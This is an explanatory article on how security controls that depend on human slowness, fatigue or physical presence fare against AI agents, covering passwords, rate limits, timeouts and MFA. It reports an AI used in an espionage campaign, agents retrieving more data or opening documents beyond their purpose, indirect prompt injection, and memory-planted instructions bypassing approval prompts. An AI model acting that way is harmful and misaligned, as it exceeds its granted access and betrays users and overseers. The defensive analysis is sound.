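# Security controls that rely on human slowness, fatigue and physical presence, and how they fare against AI agents

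## What security controls assume about the people they govern

A security control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent, slow or reveal misuse of a system. Passwords, spending limits, locked server rooms, approval forms and access logs are all controls. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that secrets stay secret, data stay correct and the service keeps running.

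Every security control governs an actor, the person or program that performs an action. Designers have mostly had a person in mind, and they could rely on facts about people without writing them down. Ordinary programs have long been faster than people, but a script does one narrow job, and somebody has to write it and repair it when a web page changes. An AI agent is more flexible. It is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can read an unfamiliar form, fill it in, and try something else if the first attempt fails. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

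Designers rarely say outright that their security controls assume users are human and act at human speed. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) says this of BeyondCorp, the access model that Google introduced in 2014, which checks the identity and device behind a request. Valente and Zalewski, who work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, no longer think that assumption is good enough. Google's older infrastructure now struggles to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. The two have a reason to dwell on BeyondCorp's faults because they are promoting its successor, but they are also criticising their own employer's design.

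### Three human limits

A human limit is a property of people that a control relies on. There are three that matter for security.

Some security controls rely on people being slow, getting tired and being in only one place at a time. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and a thief who tries one every two seconds needs more than five hours to try them all. A shop that asks for a written explanation with every refund may not read the explanations closely, because few customers have the patience to invent forty of them. A bank that requires customers to bring a passport to the counter can assume that nobody will be at two counters at once.

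Many controls rely on more than one of these. The bicycle thief is slow, but he will also get bored long before the five hours are up, and he has to stand in the street the whole time, where the owner might come back. He could still steal the bicycle, but the time, boredom and risk of being caught are enough to protect most bicycles.

### The work factor

For half a century, computer security has used the term "work factor" for the effort or resources an actor must spend to defeat a control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. It then adds two from analysts of physical security, including the work factor, and warns that these apply only imperfectly to computers. Designers should compare the work factor with a likely attacker's resources.

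Their example is a password of four letters. With 26 letters to choose from at each position, the number of possible passwords is

26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 26⁴ = 456,976.

Saltzer and Schroeder say one might consider a four-letter password adequate if the attacker has to enter each guess at a terminal. Against an attacker with a large computer that can try a million passwords a second, they say the same password would be "a minor barrier".

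They give no typing speed, but at one guess every five seconds, all 456,976 guesses would take 2,284,880 seconds, or about 26 days of nonstop typing. Someone typing eight hours a day would need about 79 days. On average the right password turns up halfway through, so the expected time is half as long. At a million guesses a second, the whole list takes 0.46 seconds. The password and the program that checks it haven't changed, but the actor is five million times faster, which makes a once adequate control nearly worthless.

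At a million guesses a second, a password of eight random letters lasts about two and a half days and one of nine letters about two months. The designer therefore has to more than double the password's length to restore the protection that slow typing provided. The alternative is to cap wrong attempts, which works the same way at any guessing speed.

Passwords are an unusually simple case, though, because their work factor can be calculated. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this can't be done directly for many mechanisms, because no systematic series of guesses will defeat them. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation, and estimates of how long that takes are unreliable. Searching for mistakes has traditionally been skilled human labour, so its price also depended on how many patient experts there were and what they thought worth their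 time. Valente and Zalewski report that attackers can now be patient, and that they use automated agents to test targets they once considered low in value, but they give no figure for this change. A control's work factor can therefore fall a long way without its owner having a measurement that shows it.

### Protection by inconvenience

The effort it takes to do something can protect people even where nobody designed a control. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this kind of protection a latent structural constraint. It is a by-product of the technology of the day, unlike an explicit constraint such as a fence, which someone puts up to keep others out. One of his examples is the paper court record. These records were public, and some contained social security numbers and financial data, but finding that information meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for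 the files and reading through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so lawmakers had no need to forbid it. When searchable records appeared on public websites, the protection disappeared without any legislature voting to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar problem in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for one man's rap sheet, a compiled history of arrests and convictions, and argued that he had almost no privacy left to lose because the events in it had been public. The Court disagreed, adopting the Government's phrase "practical obscurity" and holding that entries scattered through courthouses, archives and police stations across the country are very different from a single computerised summary.

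Surden warns that such protection often ends abruptly. A law that people sometimes break still deters some of them, but a structural constraint tends to stop almost everyone while the act is difficult and hardly anyone once a new technology makes it easier. Policymakers who never noticed the constraint will not notice its absence until the harm has begun.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured one such drop in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a study of people who write online under a pseudonym. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names it proposed were right. It took minutes, where a human investigator could take hours, and cost $1 to $4 per profile.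 The researchers note that people who advertise their real names are easier to find than people who are hiding, so the 67% is probably too high for a careful pseudonymous writer. In a harder test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the researchers judged that the agent had correctly identified 9 out of 33. They stress that the agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would have recognised. Pseudonymous writers had therefore been relying on the cost of an investigator's time to keep them from being identified.

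### Whose agent is acting

The same fast, tireless activity can come from an attacker, a customer or a colleague, and each calls for a different response.

An agent may be working for an outside attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do 80–90% of the work. Humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign, and at its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. In such cases the defender wants the control to stop the intruder altogether, and any part of it that depended on the intruder's working hours no longer helps.

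An AI agent may be acting with a customer's permission, for example to compare insurance quotes, book a table or dispute a bill. A business that blocks everything faster than a person will block this customer too. If it lets the agent in, a rule that worked only because no person would ask for two hundred quotes in an afternoon no longer limits anything. Permission also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use its access properly. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may legitimately open sensitive resources but retrieves more than it needs, passes data to an unsuitable tool, or does something its user never intended. The paper traces this problem to another assumption in older security designs, that the things they govern behave predictably. An agent can therefore defeat a control for reasons unrelated to its speed or stamina.

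An organisation's own agent may also make a mistake. NIST lists this among the risks specific to agents. A model that no attacker has touched can still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by following its instructions literally in a way nobody wanted. Valente and Zalewski give the example of an invented agent, SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. The request passes the older checks because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid credentials. A human assistant might have hesitated on seeing the title page, but the older checks include nothing to replace that hesitation. Valente and Zalewski's newer design also checks what the employee works on and how sensitive the document is.

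One of these situations can turn into another. An outsider may take over a customer's or a company's agent by planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The attacker then has an agent with an insider's permissions, which can be very broad. Valente and Zalewski use the term "ambient authority" for the common arrangement in which an agent receives all of its human user's permissions, including ones the user never needed.

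### The actor and the checker

The controls in the examples so far all benefit from a limit in the actor, the party they restrain. Some controls also rely on a person to check, and that person's limits matter too. One is what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. An access log is another, at least if its owner reads it.

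Human limits strengthen a control when they slow an intruder and weaken it when they slow a reviewer, and for a long time the first effect made up for the second. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each request. She can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, which may be plenty for an office full of people, but an agent that sends one request a second sends that many in four minutes. She can let the queue grow or look less carefully, and the second choice leads to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for the general problem that systems acting at machine speed can act faster than humans can monitor and approve, and some of what they do in the meantime may be irreversible.

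Reviewers can be misled as well as overwhelmed by volume. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that many security systems implicitly depend on people to notice anomalies, challenge recommendations and approve changes, often under time pressure. When an AI system also writes the summary that the reviewer reads, a fluent explanation can lead her to overlook missing evidence. An attacker who influences what she sees may not need to defeat any technical control. No measured failure rate supports this argument, but it does mean that giving the reviewer more time will not always be enough.

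Human limits have also held defenders back. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes security measures that organisations left unused because they demanded too much effort, too much scarce expertise or a faster reaction than a person can manage. One example is the complete formal specification of a security protocol, which may be worth the labour for a widely used protocol but not for an obscure one. Agents with what the paper calls "cognitive stamina" could make such measures worthwhile in more cases. Valente and Zalewski similarly propose using AI to investigate suspicious access in minutes, where people took hours or days. They present this as a vision for Google and the industry, and give no error rates. Their system can still involve people in some of the riskier cases, by asking an employee to touch a security key or by holding a bulk export until a manager approves it.

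## How to find the hidden assumption in a control

To find out which human limits a control relies on, an assessor usually has to work backwards from the control. Asking a few questions in a fixed order makes this easier.

### The questions

The assessor begins by listing the controls. The obvious ones, such as passwords and spending limits, will be in the security policy. The form that takes twenty minutes to fill in and the office that opens only on weekdays probably won't be, though they may limit misuse just as much. Surden calls these latent constraints. One way to find them is to go through everything a user can do and ask what would happen if someone did it a thousand times in a morning. If the result would be alarming and no rule forbids it, inconvenience has been acting as the control.

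The assessor writes down what each control should stop. A control may serve two purposes, which need separate lines in the review. Suppose a hospital asks staff for a written reason whenever they open the record of a patient who isn't theirs. Writing a reason is a nuisance, which discourages idle curiosity, and the reasons give an auditor something to read later. An agent can write a plausible reason in a second, so the nuisance disappears. The auditor still gets written reasons, possibly far more than she can read.

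The assessor then imagines that the actor is a thousand times faster, never tires, has no body and can run in many copies. Making these changes one at a time works best, because a control can survive one and not another. A limit of ten downloads per account per day holds however fast the actor works, but it doesn't account for stamina. Someone who uses the full allowance on 20 days a year takes 200 files, while an agent that uses it every day takes 3,650. Five copies of the agent sharing one account still get ten downloads a day in total, but five copies with an account each get fifty. Having no body can help the defender, since an agent can't pick up a key from a reception desk, but that protection is lost if the desk will post keys to anyone who emails.

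The download example also shows why it matters whose credential the actor holds. A credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, proves to a system who is acting. An agent with its own credential can have its own permissions, limits and log entries. An agent that borrows an employee's credential gets her permissions, and the log records its actions under her name. Sign-in rules do little to prevent this. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST SP 800-63B-4, sets out NIST's current rules for signing in to US government services. It says the rules guard against the theft of credentials but do not try to stop users from sharing them willingly, as an employee does when she gives her login to an agent, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing.

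Finally, the assessor asks whether the server enforces the rule or the page only hides the button, since a program can often send the request without loading the page.

### The four verdicts

Each line of the review ends in one of four verdicts. A control *holds* if it works as well against an agent as against a person. It *holds if reset* when the mechanism is sound but somebody chose its numbers with people in mind, as with the ten downloads a day. It *fails* when it depends entirely on the actor's slowness, boredom or physical presence. It *shifts the burden* when it now sends a human checker more cases than she can examine properly.

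A verdict applies to one purpose and one kind of actor. The hospital's form fails as a deterrent to curiosity, but as a record for the auditor it shifts the burden onto her. This shift is easy to miss because the control still appears to work, with requests coming in, a person approving them and the log filling up. To check for it, the assessor can multiply the expected number of cases by the minutes each one deserves and compare the result with the hours the checker has.

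### Why a count limit survives a faster actor

A count limit caps the number of attempts, however long they take. Temoshok and colleagues require a sign-in service to disable an authenticator (the password, code generator or other thing the user signs in with) after at most 100 failures in a row on one account. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. NIST chose 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering a locked account, and agencies may set a lower number.

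Someone who types a guess every five seconds reaches the cap and is locked out in a little over eight minutes. An actor a thousand times faster is locked out in half a second. Both have the same 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly before then.

Now suppose the service had no cap and its owner relied on people giving up. A person might well lose patience after 100 guesses, so for years the owner would see no difference from having a cap. But that limit would depend on boredom, which wouldn't stop an agent. At a thousand times the typist's speed, an agent makes a million guesses in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, which is enough, on average, for one correct guess.

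The cap therefore still serves its main purpose, but two of the other questions reveal weaknesses. It counts failures on a single account, so it doesn't limit the total across many accounts. It also lets a hostile program lock out a legitimate user in half a second, and she then has to register the authenticator again, perhaps with help from support staff. To make such lockouts less likely, Temoshok and colleagues allow services to add a test for bots, or a wait after each failure that grows from 30 seconds up to an hour. The wait might make a person give up, but it only slows a program down, so the service still needs the cap.

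### A worked example: the inactivity timeout

Many services end a session after a period of inactivity to protect someone who signs in and walks away from the desk, leaving the account open to whoever sits down next. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish this inactivity timeout from an overall timeout, which limits the length of a session regardless of activity. The timeout values they give depend on how confident the service needs to be about who is signing in.

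| Assurance level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic confidence) | No more than 30 days (recommended) | Optional |
| 2 (high confidence) | No more than 24 hours (recommended) | No more than 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 (very high confidence) | No more than 12 hours (mandatory) | No more than 15 minutes (recommended) |

Every level must have some overall timeout, but only the 12-hour figure is binding.

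The inactivity timeout ends a session that "has not had activity from the subscriber", meaning the user. But the service only receives requests from software. Temoshok and colleagues describe a session as a connection between the service and the software the user is running, such as a browser. When a person did all the clicking, the browser went quiet once the user left. An agent working in the browser can keep sending requests after the user has gone.

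Suppose an employee signs in to a level 3 service at 9:00, starts an agent processing invoices and leaves at 9:10. Without the agent, the session would end at 9:25. With it, each request restarts the 15-minute inactivity clock, so the session stays open until the overall timeout at 21:00. That leaves the account open and unattended for 11 hours and 50 minutes instead of 15 minutes. The agent's speed doesn't matter, because one that sent a request every ten minutes, slower than almost any clerk, would have the same effect. The inactivity timeout fails because it relies on the user eventually stopping to eat or go home.

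So the inactivity timeout fails for as long as the agent keeps working. If the invoices run out at 9:30, the timeout ends the session at 9:45 as usual. A further weakness at level 2 is that the service may let a user resume an idle session with only a password or a biometric check, so an agent that also holds the password could resume it without her.

The overall timeout still applies, because it runs from the last sign-in regardless of activity. To continue after 21:00 at level 3, the employee has to sign in again in full, with two kinds of proof and with authentication intent, which is evidence that she responded explicitly to this particular request. NIST also requires the service to stop accepting the session's secret, the value that identifies the browser from one request to the next, once the time is up, so it isn't enough to show a message on the screen.

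The time limit still holds, but a faster actor can do more within it. A person who acts once every ten seconds can perform 4,320 actions in 12 hours, and an actor a thousand times faster can perform 4.32 million. To get back to 4,320, the service would have to cut the session to 43 seconds. Nobody could work like that, and Temoshok and colleagues warn that continually asking for credentials drives people to workarounds. If the purpose is to limit damage, the verdict is "holds if reset", and a sensible reset would cap the number or value of actions in a session. A somewhat shorter session might also help.

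### What expert reviews have concluded

Several recent reviews reach a similar conclusion about identity systems in general. All of them are based on expert judgement, and none includes measurements of how often a control fails when an agent uses it.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda from the policy research organisation RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other institutions. It covers authentication, authorisation and accounting, which means checking who is acting, deciding what they may do and recording what they did. The researchers conclude that approaches designed for human users do not fully account for the scale, speed and behaviour of AI agents. Existing systems are built for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas an agent may exist only briefly and work across several organisations. The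 researchers treat approval fatigue, and the rubber-stamping it leads to, as a systemic risk, and they doubt that sign-off by two agents is worth as much as sign-off by two people. One of their proposed projects would sort existing permission mechanisms into those that suffice, those that need extending and those that need replacing, much as the review above does for controls in general.

The researchers interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then scored possible projects at a workshop, and seven more experts estimated the effort involved. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. That ranking is fragile, because the researchers converted a score of four out of five into 10 points and a five into 100. If all 14 participants scored the item, one person switching between four and five would move its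 average by about 6.4 points, enough to put it first or fifth. The researchers also calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. Permission frameworks did much worse on this measure, scoring 0.03 against 2.29 for the top item.

The workshop chose and ranked the topics, but individual experts wrote the analysis, so the conclusion about systems built for people is their view and was not decided by a vote of the 14. Some of these experts have a commercial interest. Irregular sells security assessments, and another author co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents. The agenda discloses both interests, and RAND sent the agenda to independent reviewers who had read the disclosure.

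Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the same point more strongly, calling traditional identity management "structurally inadequate" for AI agents because its designers had mainly human users in mind. Their taxonomy lists 37 kinds of risk in eight groups, drawing on documented incidents, regulation, surveys of practice and threat intelligence. These sources can show that a risk exists but not how common it is, and some of the incidents are only loosely related to AI agents. For example, the largest loss they mention, $5.4 to $10 billion from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, came from a faulty update to security software. They also point out that an agent can carry out a long series of steps, each properly authorised, and reach a result that nobody would have approved. An assessor who examines controls one at a time could overlook this.

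Official guidance specific to agents is still to come. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in values the catalogue leaves open. The project's web page was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In early December, the page still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. Its newest draft was an outline from January about predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast things such as machine breakdowns.

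In that outline, NIST (2026) places the volume on agents last of five and expects to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST already extends least privilege to AI agents, giving each actor only the access its task needs, and suggests separate, unshared identities for several kinds of automated service.

The overlays may still miss some controls that depend on human limits. NIST develops them by matching known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that an organisation already has the ordinary controls for a system of moderate importance, though it has asked for comments on that assumption and may revise it. The template for each control includes a line for assumptions, but the examples cover matters such as whether access to the AI system runs through the organisation's existing identity system. None mentions whether the control worked because its users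 were slow, got tired or had to be there in person.

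## Passwords, one-time codes and sign-in prompts

When someone signs in, the service receives only a password, a code or a digital signature over the network, and treats it as evidence that the right person sent it. The harder it is for anyone or anything else to send the same thing, the stronger that evidence is.

Services ask users for up to three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something about their body, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two different kinds, so a thief with the password still needs the phone.

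### How each method works

A **password** is a secret that the user and the service have agreed on. The service keeps a scrambled version, called a hash, that is hard to turn back into the original. When someone enters a password, the service scrambles it the same way and compares the two. A match shows only that the sender knows the password. Passwords rely on guessers being slow or giving up, but because human memory is limited, people choose passwords that are easy to remember and therefore easy to guess. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the chapter of its sign-in guidelines that covers each method, requires services to reject common and stolen passwords and to set a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only proof. Services must also let password managers fill the password in, so it is normal for a program to enter a password for its owner.

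A **six-digit code** usually comes from an app on the user's phone, though some services send one by text message instead. The app and the service share a secret key, and each combines it with the current time to calculate the same six digits, which the user copies onto the sign-in page. A correct code shows that whoever entered it could read the phone a moment ago, or was in touch with somebody who could. The method relies on nobody trying very many of the million possible codes, and on the phone being in one place, with its owner.

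With a **push prompt**, the service sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and she taps "approve" or "deny", so there is no code to guess. An approval shows that somebody with the phone tapped "approve". In the simplest version, nothing connects that tap to a particular sign-in page, so the user has to remember whether she is signing in at that moment. Because the method depends on her attention, it is weaker when she is tired.

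A **passkey** uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The service holds the public key and the user's device holds the private one. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The user normally unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A cloud account can copy many passkeys between a user's devices. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, can instead keep the private key where no software can copy it.

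Guessing a passkey is impractical. NIST asks for a security strength of at least 112 bits, so breaking the key takes about 2¹¹² ≈ 5 × 10³³ operations. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about 160 trillion years. The PIN that unlocks the key can be short because it works only on the device itself, which must stop accepting attempts after at most ten wrong ones in a row. A thief with the device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN in ten tries.

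Passkeys also remove a demand on the user's attention. A user can type a password or code into a convincing copy of her bank's website, and the copy's operator can pass it straight on to the bank. With a passkey, the device chooses the key according to the site's verified domain name, so the copy never receives a signature that the bank would accept. NIST calls this property "phishing resistance" and specifies that it must work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in), which rules out codes and push prompts.

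### What a cap on attempts covers

NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account, so an attacker guessing a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, however fast the guesses are made. NIST calls this "rate limiting", but it limits the number of guesses, and it applies to each account separately.

Suppose a criminal has the passwords to 10,000 accounts at a service and makes 100 guesses at the six-digit code for each. Every account is within its limit, but the expected number of correct guesses is

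10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,

and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The service has to count failures across accounts to notice. Attackers do the same with passwords when they try a few common ones on a great many accounts, which is known as password spraying.

The count also starts again when the real user signs in successfully, so it doesn't limit the total number of guesses over the life of an account. It only covers guesses that pass through the service. Someone who steals the file of hashed passwords can test guesses on her own computers, where no cap applies. The defence against this is the work factor, the amount of computation each guess takes. NIST requires a hashing method that deliberately makes this amount large, and recommends that services increase it as computers get faster. It also recommends a further step that uses a secret key stored separately, which makes guessing impractical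 for a thief who has only the file.

### The Microsoft flaw of 2024

A limit on wrong codes can also fail if it applies to each session, meaning a single visit to the sign-in page, rather than to the account. In December 2024 the company Oasis Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft's MFA, which Microsoft had already fixed. The sign-in service allowed ten wrong codes in a row per session, and according to *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass* (Hason, 2025), no rate limit applied across sessions. Against a person at a keyboard, a per-session limit works almost as well as a per-account one because starting new sessions is slow and tiring, but this depends on the guesser working at human pace.

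An allowance for slow users made the flaw worse. Authenticator apps typically show a new code every 30 seconds, and the standard behind them encourages services to accept a code for somewhat longer, in case the clocks disagree or the user is slow. Microsoft accepted each code for about three minutes, which gave an attacker about six times as long to guess it.

Within those three minutes the researchers had a 3% chance of finding the right code. That corresponds to about 30,000 guesses, where a person typing one every five seconds would make 36. The chance of at least one success in 24 such periods is

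1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52,

so the odds passed one in two after about 70 minutes. This slightly understates the problem, because it ignores the other codes that became valid in the meantime. The researchers succeeded several times in their tests, and the account holder received no warning. They did need to know the username and password first, as SecurityWeek points out, so the flaw removed the second proof and left the first in place.

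Microsoft acknowledged the report on 24 June 2024, introduced a temporary fix on 4 July and a permanent one on 9 October. The details are confidential, but Hason says that a much stricter limit now begins after a number of failures and lasts about half a day. If, for illustration, the service blocked all guesses for half a day after every 100 failures, a guesser would get 200 attempts a day. With only one code valid at a time, it would take about nine and a half years to have a 50% chance of guessing one. A cap like NIST's would end the attempt after the first 100 failures.

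Oasis also recommends telling account holders about failed second codes. A wrong code after a correct password is more serious than a wrong password, because it may mean somebody else has the password. It is also rarer, whereas wrong passwords are so common that alerts about them are mostly false alarms.

### Push prompts and fatigue

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes the best-known failure of the push prompt. An attacker, who had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, repeatedly tried to sign in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and internal tools, and downloaded some internal messages and information from an invoice management tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps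 or the databases that hold sensitive customer data.

The attacker needed the contractor to approve only one request. Sending another takes almost no effort, particularly if a program does it. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, says that attackers can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time, and that users may press accept by accident or just to make them stop.

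A single prompt can be enough. Weinert (2022) reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an attacker has the passwords of 200 employees and each responds independently, the chance that at least one approves the first prompt is about 87%. Weinert doesn't say how the rate changes with repeated prompts. Microsoft attributed 382,000 attacks to MFA fatigue in 2022, according to Tech.co.

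Microsoft responded with number matching, in which the sign-in page shows a two-digit number that the user must type into the app on her phone. If someone else started the sign-in, she can't see the number, so she can no longer let them in by tapping a button out of irritation. Weinert says that number matching, together with a display of the location and application behind each request, eliminated fatigue attacks in studies of live customer environments. This claim comes from the company that makes the product, and the post gives no sample size. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported that Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its app.

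Number matching still depends on the user not sharing the number. Risky Biz News noted that attackers posing as IT staff had persuaded employees to share these numbers, and recommended cryptographic sign-in where it is available.

NIST has since made a similar change. Its current rules no longer accept a method in which the user compares two numbers and taps approve, because she may approve without comparing them. She must instead transfer the secret from one device to the other by typing it or scanning a code, and NIST requires at least six digits where Weinert's version used two. It also recommends limiting the rate or total number of prompts since the last successful sign-in. Unlike most limits of this kind, this one protects the user from repeated prompts as well as restraining whoever is trying to sign in.

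### How attackers get past MFA now

More than 97% of identity-based attacks use password spraying or other brute-force guessing, according to Microsoft figures reported in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats a figure the company often cites, that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. A control that stopped only password guessing would already block more than 97%, so the 99% figure is good evidence that MFA stops bulk guessing but weak evidence that it stops an attacker who has planned a way around it.

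Attackers also still exploit prompt fatigue. Cisco Talos (2025), the networking company's threat research group, found that sending waves of push prompts was the second most common type of attack on MFA in its 2024 data, after password spraying. But many of the more successful techniques target the steps before and after the code or prompt.

One target is the session token, the secret value that identifies the browser to the service after sign-in. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the victim signs in to the real service through a website that the attacker controls. The victim completes the MFA step, and the attacker copies the session token. Daily Security Review reports that one such campaign targeted 35,000 users in 13,000 organisations over three days in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Breaking the code*, these attacks get past MFA that isn't phishing-resistant. A passkey would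 not have signed a sign-in request from the attacker's site. For organisations that still use codes, Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) suggests also checking the location and state of the device behind each sign-in.

Attackers can also exploit enrolment. An attacker who registers her own phone on somebody's account can answer the prompts herself. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that fraudulent device registrations in Cisco Talos data rose by 178% from 2024 to 2025, though a growth rate doesn't show how common they are. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a lure, gained lasting MFA access to accounts and then read files and email. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation*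 therefore recommends controls on enrolment as well as phishing-resistant sign-in.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report from the incident response company Mandiant, also describes attackers who call IT help desks to get around MFA. Email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025. Voice phishing was the way in for 11% of the cases where Mandiant could identify one, second only to software exploits at 32%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures cover intrusions serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so they don't describe attacks in general.

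A person can hold only one phone conversation at a time. Software that can talk convincingly would remove that limit, but none of the figures above separates attacks by AI agents from those by people or ordinary scripts. Microsoft (2026) says that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful degree. For now, the figures show where MFA is weak, and an assessor has to judge how much more often agents will attack those weaknesses.

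### What a touch on a security key shows

Many security keys have a button or metal contact that the user must touch before the key will sign. Without this requirement, a signature would prove only that the key was plugged in. The touch provides authentication intent, which is evidence that the user explicitly responded to the request. NIST wants this evidence to make it harder for something else, such as malware on the user's computer, to use the key without her knowledge.

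NIST lets the user respond by pressing a button, reinserting the key, or typing in a code from an app. A picture of her face isn't always enough, because a phone's front camera may capture it while she is doing something else. Where that could happen, she must also tap a physical or on-screen button.

Some of these responses are easier for an AI agent to supply than others. A program can type a code if it can read it, and may be able to press an on-screen button if it controls that screen, but it can't put a finger on a metal contact. NIST's rules require the authenticator itself to establish intent. This helps when the authenticator is a phone and the agent runs on a laptop, but helps much less when both are on the same machine. An assessor who reads that a method "demonstrates intent" should therefore ask whether software could have made the response.

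Touching a security key shows only that somebody pressed it at that moment. The key can also require a PIN or fingerprint to narrow down who it was. But after sign-in, the service no longer checks the key and instead recognises the browser by its session token. NIST says that browser cookies, where these tokens are usually kept, maintain a session but do not count as authentication. At NIST's strictest level, a session can last 12 hours, so the service may go that long without requiring another touch.

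### When the user lets the agent in

Suppose an employee signs in to a purchasing system with her security key, then tells the agent in her browser to reorder supplies. The sign-in check detects nothing wrong, and the system treats the agent's requests as hers. It would do the same for a thief with a copy of her session token. Unlike the thief, the agent has her permission, but the system cannot detect that.

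This arrangement is becoming common. AI browsers, which build an AI assistant into the web browser, were in daily use at more than 40% of the organisations in data Microsoft summarised in November 2026. They were the first point of infection in incidents involving 57 malware families, but that figure doesn't show how often an agent misused a session its user had opened.

An agent may be able to complete a sign-in without the customer. Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an order, and the shop emails a six-digit code to confirm her identity. If the agent can read her mailbox, it can enter the code while she is asleep. The shop then has a record of a correct password and a correct code, and may well conclude that the customer was present.

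NIST forbids sending sign-in codes by email, for security reasons that predate AI agents. The ban doesn't cover codes that confirm an email address or help someone recover an account, and the rules bind only US government services, so private companies can still email sign-in codes. For codes sent to a phone, NIST allows the code and the sign-in page to be on the same device, provided the device does not pass information from one channel to the other "without the claimant's participation". An agent that can read the messages and type in the browser can transfer the code without the user, which breaks this rule, but a service would have difficulty checking whether a user's laptop complies.

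Access to a mailbox is also dangerous because outsiders can write to it. Some agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, and an attacker who can send text to the agent may be able to plant an instruction in that memory. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, found that email was the most common route. The team also saw approval prompts fail because people ignored them or because an instruction in the agent's memory bypassed them. An agent with access to email may therefore read the user's sign-in codes and a stranger's instructions in the same place. These findings come from tests, and Microsoft's summary includes no count of real break-ins of this kind.

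Strengthening the sign-in method does little to keep out an agent that the user lets in. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named human sponsor, instead of having it use an employee's account.

### Which methods hold

The table shows how each method fares at the moment of sign-in. The middle column covers an outside attacker's agent. The last column covers an agent trying to sign in on behalf of a user, with permission, where the control is meant to ensure that the user takes part.

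| Method | Outside attacker's agent | Agent signing in for its user |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Holds against guessing if the service caps attempts; fails once somebody steals the password | Fails if the agent has the password or can use her password manager |
| Six-digit code | Holds against guessing if the cap applies to the whole account; fails if the user enters the code on a false site | Fails if the agent can read the code |
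| Simple push prompt | Fails | Shifts the burden to the user, who gets a prompt for each sign-in |
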